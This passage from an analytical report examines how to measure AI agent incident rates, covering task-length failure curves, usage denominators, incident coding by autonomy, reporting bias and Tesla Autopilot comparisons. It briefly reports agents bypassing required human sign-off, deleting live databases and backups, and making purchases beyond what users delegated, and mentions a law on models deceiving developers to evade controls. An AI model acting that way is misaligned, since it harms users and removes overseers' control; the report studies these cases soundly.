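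This reading of the data may also be wrong. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10%. Runs that are still going after several hours will mostly be on the 10% tasks, so the average risk falls with time even though the risk for each task stays the same. Ord warned about this in a footnote to the original analysis.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length that seems to show a falling risk is equally compatible with a risk that rises within every task. With a *k* of 1.5, a task that fails 1% of the time at ten actions would fail 97% of the time at 500. The same kind of curve is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 10%, 39% or 97% for the 500-action version of a given task.

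Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information, because they show how much failure depends on the task itself. Zhao used repeated attempts in METR's data and found no clear sign of falling risk in any of the main analyses. The results pointed to rising risk for all five of the most capable models in the older data, and for three of the five in the newer data that had suitable repeats. But this interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be on their own.

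Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it failed. Qwen3-8B tried 100 problems eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger gap between 48-step and 96-step versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic puzzles differ from agent tasks, and both models are small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial coding agent. Still, the result is evidence against treating the risk per action as a fixed property of a model.

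The assumption that mistakes are independent also looks doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a manual review of failed runs on three agent benchmarks, which estimated that earlier errors had led to later ones in 20%, 33% and 48% of failures, though the reviewers judged subjectively which steps were wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

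If mistakes cluster, fewer tasks fail but the failures are worse. At an error rate of 0.1% per action, a 500-action task contains 0.5 mistakes on average. If mistakes came only in groups of five, 10% of tasks would go wrong, compared with 39% if mistakes were independent, and each failed task would contain five mistakes. An analyst who counted incidents per task would see a low rate and a high severity.

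All of this evidence is about whether agents complete their tasks, and most unfinished tasks harm nobody. Incident risk could follow a different pattern because it depends heavily on the few actions that can do lasting damage. Comparisons should use tasks of similar length, and the 39% should be treated as an illustration of compounding rather than a forecast.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

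The most direct public measurement of agent actions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. Of these calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

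With nearly a million calls, chance alone would move the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points. Labelling errors are a much bigger concern. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they checked the labels against internal data where they could. If Claude wrongly flagged just one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the flagged calls would actually be reversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. But a customer might also review an agent's work later, outside the conversation that Claude could see.

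Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than tasks, agents that make many calls dominate the results. If one coding agent edits files 500 times and 100 other agents each send one email, only 17% of the 600 calls are irreversible, but 99% of the tasks contain an irreversible action. The share of tasks with an irreversible action could therefore be much higher than the 0.8% figure for calls. Anthropic could not calculate that share because it has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions.

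The sample also mixes real work with tests. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups of calls are security evaluations, and it cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place. A test in a sealed environment adds to the denominator but cannot cause harm. If companies test their agents more before release, the incident rate per call will fall even if the agents in use are no safer.

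The largest gap in the data is the total number of calls, which Anthropic did not publish. An irreversible share of 0.8% means 8 million irreversible actions a month if Anthropic's customers make a billion calls, and 800 million if they make a hundred billion. Anthropic also published the shares for only one period, from late 2025 to early 2026, so an analyst cannot yet tell whether irreversible actions are becoming a larger share of calls. A second sample labelled in the same way would show this, even without the total.

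Human involvement in the sample also decreases with task difficulty, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. If customers give agents harder work over time, supervision will probably fall as failures rise. Someone comparing supervised and unsupervised calls would then attribute some failures to the lack of supervision when harder tasks caused them.

### What tool downloads measure

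The most detailed public time series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Developers publish them in bundles called servers. A calendar server, for example, might contain one tool that reads appointments and another that creates them.

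Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending money. Human experts agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. Action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24%. Total monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

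These figures imply that downloads of action tools rose about 420-fold, from about 21,600 to 9.1 million. However, the action share starts in November 2024, while the figure of 80,000 downloads is for January 2025. If the share had already risen by January, growth from then on was smaller. It could be as low as 175-fold, in the unlikely case that the share had already reached 65%. With AISI's starting share of 24%, the rise would be about 470-fold. "Roughly 400-fold" is a reasonable but imprecise summary.

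The figure also counts installations, and the number of actions per installation is unknown. A developer may install a tool and try it only twice, or install it once and let an agent call it all day. A coding agent that starts a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time, while a chatbot can use a remotely hosted server millions of times without downloading it. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies use routinely.

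The counting method adds further uncertainty. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. The action share treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so someone who installs a calendar server only to read appointments still adds to the count for action tools. And because MCP appeared only in November 2024, some of the growth must come from developers who switched to it from custom connections, and their agents may already have been taking the same actions.

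The study is good evidence that agents have gained many more ways to act, and that developers increasingly choose tools that let agents act. It is much weaker evidence of how many actions agents take. Dividing incidents by these downloads would implausibly suggest that agents had become hundreds of times safer in little more than a year.

### Newer usage figures

Cohere's *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026) found 696,291 tools on 123,069 MCP servers in May 2026. That is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but most of the difference may come from the method. Cohere, an AI company, searched seven directories, while Stein relied on two main sources and discarded servers that no user had starred on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cohere describes its data as a measure of supply, since a published tool may have no users. The data also exclude private tools that companies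 build for their own systems, and these may include many of those that can do the most damage.

Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, come closer to measuring use. According to Stein, by late 2025 tool calling accounted for about 15% of the platform's tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Token counts still do not show how many actions agents took, because a call that reads a long document can use thousands of times as many tokens as one that deletes it.

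A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This average would give total running time, a usable denominator, if Anthropic also published the total number of users. The 400,000 sessions are a sample, so dividing the known Claude Code incidents by them would greatly overstate the risk.

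### Why the totals are hard to get

Companies have commercial reasons not to publish counts of agent actions. A monthly count of tool calls would help rivals estimate a developer's revenue and computing costs, and a breakdown by industry would show them which customers to pursue. Journalists would also find it easier to calculate an incident rate for a company that published its denominator than for a competitor that didn't.

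Privacy is a good reason for not releasing logs, which can contain medical records, passwords and trade secrets. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has removed names from the data. These concerns are a poor reason to withhold totals, because the number of tool calls made by all customers in a month doesn't identify anyone.

Some counts do not exist anywhere. Anthropic can see a request to delete a file but often cannot see whether the customer's software carried it out, whether the file was a test file, or whether an employee approved the deletion first. The customer may know all three but cannot see other customers' activity. The actions of open-weight models are even harder to count, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines, and the developer receives no record of what they do.

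There is also no agreed unit. Anthropic counts tool calls on its API and sessions in Claude Code, AISI counts downloads, and OpenRouter counts tokens. Without knowing how many calls a typical session contains or how many tokens a typical call uses, nobody can add these figures. Anthropic notes that the field has not settled on a definition of an agent.

### Legal duties to report

New laws will produce more incident reports but little data for the denominator. Sidhu and colleagues compare the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and in each law particular kinds of events trigger the duty. Under the AI Act, the triggers include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. California's include deaths or injuries that result from the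 theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over a model.

California's law also covers some events that harm nobody. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An earlier version of New York's law applied only to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition.

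None of these triggers depends on how much people use a system. A company with two critical incidents in a billion tasks has to file as many reports as a company with two in a thousand. The same gap appears in proposals for better reporting systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and proposes a framework of seven design choices. These include who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards, but not whether to collect exposure data.

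Regulators might still obtain usage figures through their other powers, or through the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. That would help outside analysts only if the regulators published the figures.

Santoro expected incident reporting under the EU's AI Act to begin in August 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a later regulation postponed the deadline for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Incident reporting for those systems may have been delayed too. The postponement was part of a package meant to simplify the Act, but Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it mostly gave Brussels more time. Legislators could use the delay to add a duty to report exposure, which would be far easier to introduce before companies have built their reporting systems.

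### A minimal disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. For each product and quarter, a company would report the number of tasks, tool calls and irreversible actions, split by whether a person approved the actions before they took effect. It would exclude its own tests and, as far as possible, those of its customers. It would also report how many tasks fell into each range of length, such as fewer than ten actions or more than 100, so that analysts could compare tasks of similar length.

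The company would need to count incidents in the same unit as its denominator. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. If the denominator is tasks, every task that caused harm should count, even if one bug caused them all. Otherwise the rate will seem to improve whenever the company gains customers.

If a model labels the actions, the company should publish the model's error rate and either use the same version every quarter or relabel an old sample whenever it changes versions. A newer model may be better at recognising irreversible actions, which would raise their measured share even if the agents behaved as before.

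A company that wants to keep its totals secret could publish an index that sets every quantity at 100 in the first quarter. Suppose that a year later the index is 180 for tasks and 400 for irreversible actions, while the number of incidents has doubled from 10 to 20. An analyst could work out that incidents per task have risen by 11% and incidents per irreversible action have fallen by half, without learning how large the company is. The index would not allow a comparison between companies, though, because each would start at 100 whatever its size. Comparing companies would require the actual totals, which they might be more willing to give to an auditor than to the public.

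## Sorting incidents by deployment mode

If a company disclosed how many tasks it ran in each deployment mode, an analyst would have only the denominator of each failure rate. To get the numerator, the analyst would still have to sort incidents into the same modes, usually from news reports whose writers had no reason to explain who approved which actions.

### How to code an incident

Most incidents are easy to sort under the definitions of advisory and acting mode, because it is usually clear whether the system made the harmful change itself or a person acted on its output. An agent that asks permission before every command is harder to classify, because the system makes the change but a person decides whether it happens. Counting its incidents under either mode is defensible as long as the tasks in the denominator follow the same rule. If a company counts approved commands as advisory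 tasks but the analyst counts their failures as acting, the acting failure rate will be too high. The safest option is to give approved actions their own label, which the analyst can merge with either mode later.

Coders should record the role people had when the system failed, rather than what the product can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so coders can't infer the mode from the model alone. Many products also work in both modes. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. Operator bought a dozen for about $31 instead of listing the options, which makes this an acting incident. If it had listed a wrong price and the journalist had driven to the shop because of it, the incident would have been advisory.

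Official approval rules are a poor guide to who was actually in control. Amazon normally required two people to sign off changes to live systems. In December 2025, its Kiro coding agent, which had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Someone classifying the incident from the company's policy would record human approval, although nobody had approved the change.

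Wang and colleagues warn that people can fall into approving an agent's actions without reviewing them. Travellers who click "approve" on every flight without checking the date will end up with as many useless tickets as if the agent had never asked. Company logs could reveal this, since someone who approves forty commands in a minute has probably not read them, but news reports rarely contain such detail. Coders should therefore use the label "approved" to mean only that somebody gave permission, and separately note any evidence that the person checked.

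Two people should code each incident, or at least a random sample, without seeing each other's labels. They should also work without the incident's date where possible, since a coder who knows that something happened in 2026 may assume that an agent acted alone. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the coders always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters when one mode dominates, because two coders who each label a random 90% of incidents advisory would agree on about 82% of them. A high κ shows that the coders apply the rule consistently, but not that their labels are correct, because two people who read the same mistaken article can make the same mistake.

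A language model could code far more incidents than two people can, but its labels need checking too. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimates from spot checks that a model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The error rate for deployment mode could be lower because there are fewer labels to choose from, but that would need a separate test.

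Coders also need an "unknown" label. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public records usually leave out the sensitive information that would explain an agent's behaviour, and recommends that companies keep activity logs for investigators. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events and reports that the sources for 390 of them gave no outcome for the safeguards.

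Dropping the unknowns would bias the result if, say, journalists covered acting failures in more detail. It is better to calculate every rate twice, counting all the unknowns first as advisory and then as acting. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. Of the records they coded as agent action, 33% involved real harm, and that figure ranged from 27% to 42% depending on how they reassigned the debatable records. If a conclusion holds at both ends of the range, it does not depend on how the unknowns are classified.

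### Autonomy fields in existing records

The OECD's reporting framework has a field for autonomy, but the OECD's monitor does not appear to use it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items for an incident report, seven of them compulsory. The system's "maximum autonomy level" is optional. The OECD's account of how the monitor works mentions labels such as harm type, severity and country, but not autonomy. A language model writes those labels from three news articles per event, so an autonomy label made in the same way would often be a guess.

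The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, created a more useful field for the AI Incident Database. For every incident CSET classified, two coders independently judged how autonomously the system was operating at the time. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives the definitions. CSET applied its taxonomy to only about 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and stopped before most of the agent incidents happened.

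The Agent Incident Registry covers events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Its coders record the highest level of independent action the system showed in each event and ignore the product's marketing. They label the Replit agent that deleted a live database semi-autonomous, because it issued several destructive commands without approval but was working on a task a user had given it. They label a bot fully autonomous if it kept choosing and publishing posts with nobody checking them.

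| Scheme | What the coder judges | Levels, from least to most autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework (Perset and colleagues) | The most autonomy the system has | No action; low (human in the loop); medium (human on the loop); high (human out of the loop) |
| CSET taxonomy (AI Incident Database) | Autonomy at the time of the incident | Level 3: suggests, and a human chooses; Level 2: acts while a human watches and can override it; Level 1: acts with no simultaneous oversight |
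| Agent Incident Registry (Kumar and colleagues) | Independent action shown in the event | Assistant; approval-gated copilot; semi-autonomous; fully autonomous |
| 695-incident study (Wang and colleagues) | The role people held at the moment of failure | Low; high |

An analyst cannot simply merge these labels. CSET's Level 1 is the most autonomous, the reverse of what most people would expect. The schemes also disagree about approval. For example, a user might tell an agent that could run unattended to ask before each command, and then approve a bad one. That incident falls in the top level of the OECD framework, which records the system's maximum autonomy, and in Wang and colleagues' high band, which includes agents whose users only approve their proposals. It falls in CSET's least autonomous level and the second lowest level in the registry.

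Another field fits the distinction between advisory and acting mode better than the registry's autonomy labels do. Coders use it to record whether the agent acted, a person acted on the AI's output, or the AI was the target of an attack. The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records, and a person acted on its output in 36. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the registry has no measure of independent agreement. The compilers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

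The registry shows higher rates of harm for autonomous systems, but these rates alone don't establish that autonomy is dangerous, because records on different deployment modes entered the registry by different routes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm, as opposed to a demonstrated weakness, occurred in 54% of those on fully autonomous systems, 24% of those on semi-autonomous systems, and 8% each of those on assistants and approval-gated copilots. Of the 83 records on assistants, 76 came from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability reports, which seldom involve a victim. Of the 59 on fully autonomous systems, 33 came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, where somebody has usually been harmed already.

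Most of the gap disappears when only attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker are counted. Harm occurred in 6 of 7 such records for assistants, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. Approval-gated copilots account for only two of these attacks and failures, so the registry provides almost no evidence on whether approval steps prevent harm. Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the whole registry and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% for the four levels.

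### The 695-incident study

Wang and colleagues made the largest published attempt to sort incidents by the role people held. They began with all 3,754 records that were in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database on 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, which produced 979 candidates, or 950 without duplicates. They then read the source reports and excluded 135 records that did not involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They coded 453 of the remaining 695 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

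Two authors independently coded 139 of these incidents and reached a κ of 0.95 for autonomy. If that sample had the same mix of low and high autonomy as the whole set, chance agreement was about 55%, so the coders agreed on almost 98% of incidents, all but about three. That agreement is excellent for such messy material and suggests that sorting incidents into two groups is feasible.

The coding was consistent, but the searches missed about a quarter of the incidents that qualified. In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents in total. Low-autonomy incidents make up 65% of the 695 in the study, but their true share in the two databases could be anywhere from 49% to 74%, depending on which kind the searches missed.

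Wang and colleagues also sorted the incidents into 12 "failure modes", which are recurring ways that interaction between people and agents breaks down. These categories are separate from deployment modes, and one incident can fall under several failure modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 28% |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | 18% |
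| Limited visibility of what the agent does | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 44% |
| Agent exceeds what the user delegated | 170 | 91 | 35% |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 25% |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | 90% |
| Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 | 17 | 40% |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 48% |
| Behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 | 23% |
| Delegated authority expands over time | 16 | 28 | 64% |
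| Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | 9% |

All 12 failure categories occur at both levels of autonomy. The paper concludes that autonomy mostly changes the form of a failure rather than creating new kinds, but acknowledges that this partly reflects its method, because the categories were built from a set of mostly low-autonomy incidents. The category split most unevenly between the two levels fits the idea that acting mode removes the chance to step in. In one high-autonomy case, a Cursor coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

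The coding uses only two bands because incident reports rarely describe agents' approval requirements, how long they run and what they can reach consistently enough to support the finer distinctions that would have been preferable. As a result, an agent whose user approves a plan in advance and one whose user sees only a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first user could have stopped the failure.

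The study's low-autonomy label also doesn't exactly match advisory mode. In one low-autonomy case, an Amazon Alexa speaker recorded a Portland couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Nobody chose to send the recording, so this is an acting incident. Anyone reusing the study's labels as deployment modes would need to recode cases like this one.

The paper is right not to infer from its counts how common any failure is in use. The public record probably over-represents severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, and the paper has no data on how much agents were used at each level of autonomy. If 10% of all agent use was high autonomy, the 242 incidents would imply a failure rate almost five times that of low-autonomy use. If half of all use was high autonomy, the same count would imply a rate about half that of low-autonomy use. The incidents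 also span 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy ones in the later years, so comparing the autonomy bands partly compares older systems with newer ones.

### What miscoding does to the result

Small coding errors can badly distort a failure rate when one mode has many more incidents than the other. In the running example, advisory mode has 4,500 incidents in the earlier year and 6,000 in the later one, while acting mode has 1,000 and 12,000. If coders wrongly label 10% of the advisory incidents as acting in both years, acting mode gains 450 incidents in the earlier year, when it had only 10 million tasks, and 600 in the later year, when it had 150 million. Its measured failure rate then falls 42%, from 145 to 84 per million tasks, although the true fall was 20%.

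The table compares this error with the opposite one, assuming that the task counts are correct and that miscoded incidents are as severe as others in their true mode. The last two rows give the mode and within-mode effects from Kitagawa's formula, in units of harm per million tasks.

| | Correct coding | 10% of advisory incidents coded as acting | 10% of acting incidents coded as advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
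| Acting failures per million tasks | 100 → 80 (−20%) | 145 → 84 (−42%) | 90 → 72 (−20%) |
| Advisory failures per million tasks | 50 → 40 (−20%) | 45 → 36 (−20%) | 51 → 48 (−6%) |
| Harm per acting failure | 20 → 20 | 14.1 → 19.1 | 20 → 20 |
| Harm per advisory failure | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1.4 → 4.2 |
| Mode effect | +702 | +714 | +594 |
| Within-mode effect | −127 | −139 | −19 |

The first error makes acting failures look much rarer and more severe, because the mild advisory incidents lower the earlier year's average severity more than the later year's. The two distortions nearly cancel when multiplied to give harm, so the decomposition barely changes. But an analyst who looked only at failure rates or only at severity would be badly misled.

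The second error barely changes the acting figures but distorts the decomposition more. A few severe acting incidents miscoded among thousands of mild advisory ones can make advisory failures look three times as harmful as before, which hides most of the benefit from better models. Coders who are unsure about a severe incident should therefore be especially careful about coding it as advisory.

An error rate of 10% is plausible for news reports, given how many records Kumar and colleagues found debatable. Even if coders mislabelled just 2% of the advisory incidents, the acting failure rate would seem to fall by 26%. An analyst can correct for this by checking a random sample of incidents against better evidence, such as company logs. If the sample shows that 10% of advisory incidents were mislabelled as acting, the analyst can divide the 4,050 incidents labelled advisory by 0.9 to get the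 true total of 4,500, then subtract the other 450 from the acting total.

### Why mode alone is not enough

Driving is a good test of how much an analyst can learn from sorting incidents by mode, because cars have had clear levels of automation for years and miles driven are a natural denominator for incident rates. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road continuously. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system in the years discussed here. At Levels 3 to 5, the car can drive without continuous human oversight in at least some conditions.

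American crash-reporting rules separate these groups. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, explains that in June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers to report all known severe crashes at Level 2 (driver assistance) and all known crashes at Levels 3 to 5. It did not require them to report the miles driven under automation, so researchers could not calculate crash rates. The two counts are also not comparable, because a minor scrape counts at Levels 3 to 5 but not at Level 2.

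According to Tesla's published crash rates, its cars crashed 43% less often per mile between July 2018 and March 2021 with Autopilot on than when people drove them with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Goodall examined how much of that gap came from the types of road driven. Drivers in an earlier study did 93% of their Autopilot miles and 30% of their manual miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways. In a separate study of ordinary American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

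If crash risk on freeways is set to 1, the risk on other roads is 2.01. The average risk is then 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07 on Autopilot's mix of roads and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71 on the manual mix. Autopilot's crash rate would therefore be 37% lower even if it made no difference to safety on any road. Goodall found that adjusting for road type shrank Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%.

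The remaining 10% may not be due to Autopilot either, as drivers might switch it on in better weather or lighter traffic. The adjustment is also rough, because it relies on the road use of a few dozen cars and assumes that the freeway ratio for human drivers applies to Autopilot. Goodall also adjusted for age, since Tesla owners differ from the average American driver. This raised Tesla's reported crash rates by 11%, which matters for comparisons with the general public.

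In January 2023, Tesla replaced its three categories (Autopilot, active safety features only, and neither) with two, Autopilot and everything else, and revised its earlier figures. For the first quarter of 2021, the old figures were 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot and 48.8 with active safety features only, so Autopilot's rate was 51% lower. The revised figures were 21.6 with Autopilot and 101.6 without it, which made Autopilot's rate 79% lower. The new rate without Autopilot is close to the old rate for cars using neither Autopilot nor active safety features, which is odd because drivers seldom turn the safety features off. Goodall considered several explanations but could not tell which was right. Keeping the original labels on AI incidents would help prevent readers from mistaking a later change of categories for a change in safety.

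Regulators have had trouble with the same comparison. In January 2017, NHTSA announced that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag had dropped by almost 40% in Teslas after the company installed Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, which used data obtained through a lawsuit, concluded that the claim was not well founded because of problems with the mileage figures. Those problems left the exposure in each mode unclear, although the modes themselves were clear.

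The mix of roads can bias the result in the other direction for driverless cars. An earlier study by Goodall found that other vehicles rear-ended automated test cars at five times the rate for human-driven cars, but much of the difference came from the test cars' greater share of city driving. With Goodall's ratio, a driverless fleet that used no freeways would crash 88% more often per mile than cars on Autopilot's mix of roads, even if both systems were equally safe on every road.

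Companies that run driverless fleets therefore need a benchmark for human crash rates in the same places. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, calculated these rates from police reports and mileage data in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Earlier benchmarks covered only surface streets (roads other than freeways). The new ones cover freeways separately and break crashes down by severity and type. Even with a good benchmark, comparing rates of the rarest crashes takes a long time. Goodall cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that 100 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal crash rate matches the national average.

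Language models have the same problem, but it is worse because tasks vary more than roads do. People ask chatbots for emotional support and give agents access to code. Nearly all of the unhealthy dependency in Wang and colleagues' study involved low autonomy, probably because of what people use companion chatbots for. Comparing all incidents where a system advised with all those where it acted would therefore mix the effect of letting a system act with the effect of using it for different tasks.

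People classifying incidents should record the kind of task and what the system could access, as well as the deployment mode. CERT/CC's *Autonomy*, part of a scheme for scoring security flaws in AI agents, has a middle level for agents that act independently "but only in tightly bounded spaces". This level separates an agent confined to a test folder from one with the password to a live system, even if nobody is watching either.

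Each extra label leaves fewer incidents per group. Dividing the study's 242 high-autonomy incidents among five kinds of task and five years would leave about ten in each group, too few to detect any but very large changes. Software development is probably the best place to start, since programmers use AI both to suggest code and to change it directly, often in the same project.

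## Allowing for changes in what gets reported

Even perfect coding covers only recorded incidents. *Reporting propensity* is the chance that an incident gets recorded. If it rises, the record grows faster than harm does. If it differs between deployment modes, a shift towards acting mode distorts both the number of recorded incidents and their average severity.

### Why acting failures reach the record more often

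When an agent deletes a company's live database, customers notice within minutes, engineers find the command in the logs, and a journalist can explain what happened in a headline. A chatbot's bad advice about a tax form may also cost someone a lot of money, but the user may not find out for years, and may then attribute the mistake to the form rather than the chatbot.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record of it and pass that record to somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so modest differences at each one can produce a large difference in the share of incidents recorded.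 If incidents of one kind have an 80% chance of passing each stage, 26% of them reach the database, compared with 0.4% if the chance is 40%.

Conversations about suicide and self-harm provide the best evidence that bad answers are rarely recorded. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with American users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, they found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. Most of these conversations probably did not lead to harm, but even if only one in a thousand did, the database would contain about 0.1% of the incidents.

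Harm that builds up slowly is especially hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single reportable event.

Acting failures can also go unrecorded. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) points out that news coverage favours deaths and human stories over niche technical failures. An agent that wipes a hobbyist's project may get only a social media post, while a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot gets extensive coverage. The difference in reporting between modes is therefore a tendency, and its size is unknown.

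### What unequal reporting does to the running example

Suppose the record captures 1% of advisory incidents and 10% of acting incidents in both years of the running example.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 5,500 | 18,000 | 3.3-fold |
| Recorded incidents | 145 | 1,260 | 8.7-fold |
| True mean severity | 4.45 | 13.67 | 3.1-fold |
| Recorded mean severity | 14.1 | 19.1 | 1.4-fold |

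The recorded count grows too fast because acting incidents, which are ten times as likely to be recorded, make up a growing share of all incidents. The overall reporting propensity rises from 2.6% to 7%, even though journalists and editors have not changed their habits.

By contrast, the record understates the rise in mean severity. Acting incidents already make up 100 of the 145 entries in the earlier year, so the recorded average starts far too high and has little room to rise. The number of incidents and their average severity both roughly tripled, but someone reading this record would conclude that incidents had become much more common and only slightly more severe.

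Sorting by mode corrects most of this. Recorded failures per million tasks fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in advisory mode and from 10 to 8 in acting mode, both matching the true 20% fall. Mengesha and colleagues make the general point that stable biases cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. Kitagawa's formula also still gives the two effects in nearly the right proportion. On the recorded incidents, it gives a mode effect of +71.8 and a within-mode effect of −12.1, each close to a tenth of the true +702 and −127, because acting mode accounts for nearly all the harm.

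An analyst can therefore work with a very incomplete record, as long as the reporting propensity within each mode stays constant. Even small changes in it can badly distort the trend. If the propensity for acting incidents rose from 10% to 12.5%, the recorded failure rate would stay at 10 per million and hide the whole improvement. If it rose to 15%, the models would appear to have become 20% worse.

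It would help to know how many incidents the databases miss. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the total number of cases from two lists by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of cases on both. Wang and colleagues found 20 agent incidents in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both, which would imply a total of about 53. The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. But both databases depend on the news, so an incident that no journalist covers will be missing from both, and 53 is almost certainly too low.

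The method's output also doesn't show when it has failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a version of the method on three records of agents' actions with simulated gaps. It worked well when the gaps were random. But when losses were a fifth higher for the actions that one record could not show, the 95% interval contained the true total only 19% of the time and was barely wider than before.

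### Removing duplicates and composite stories

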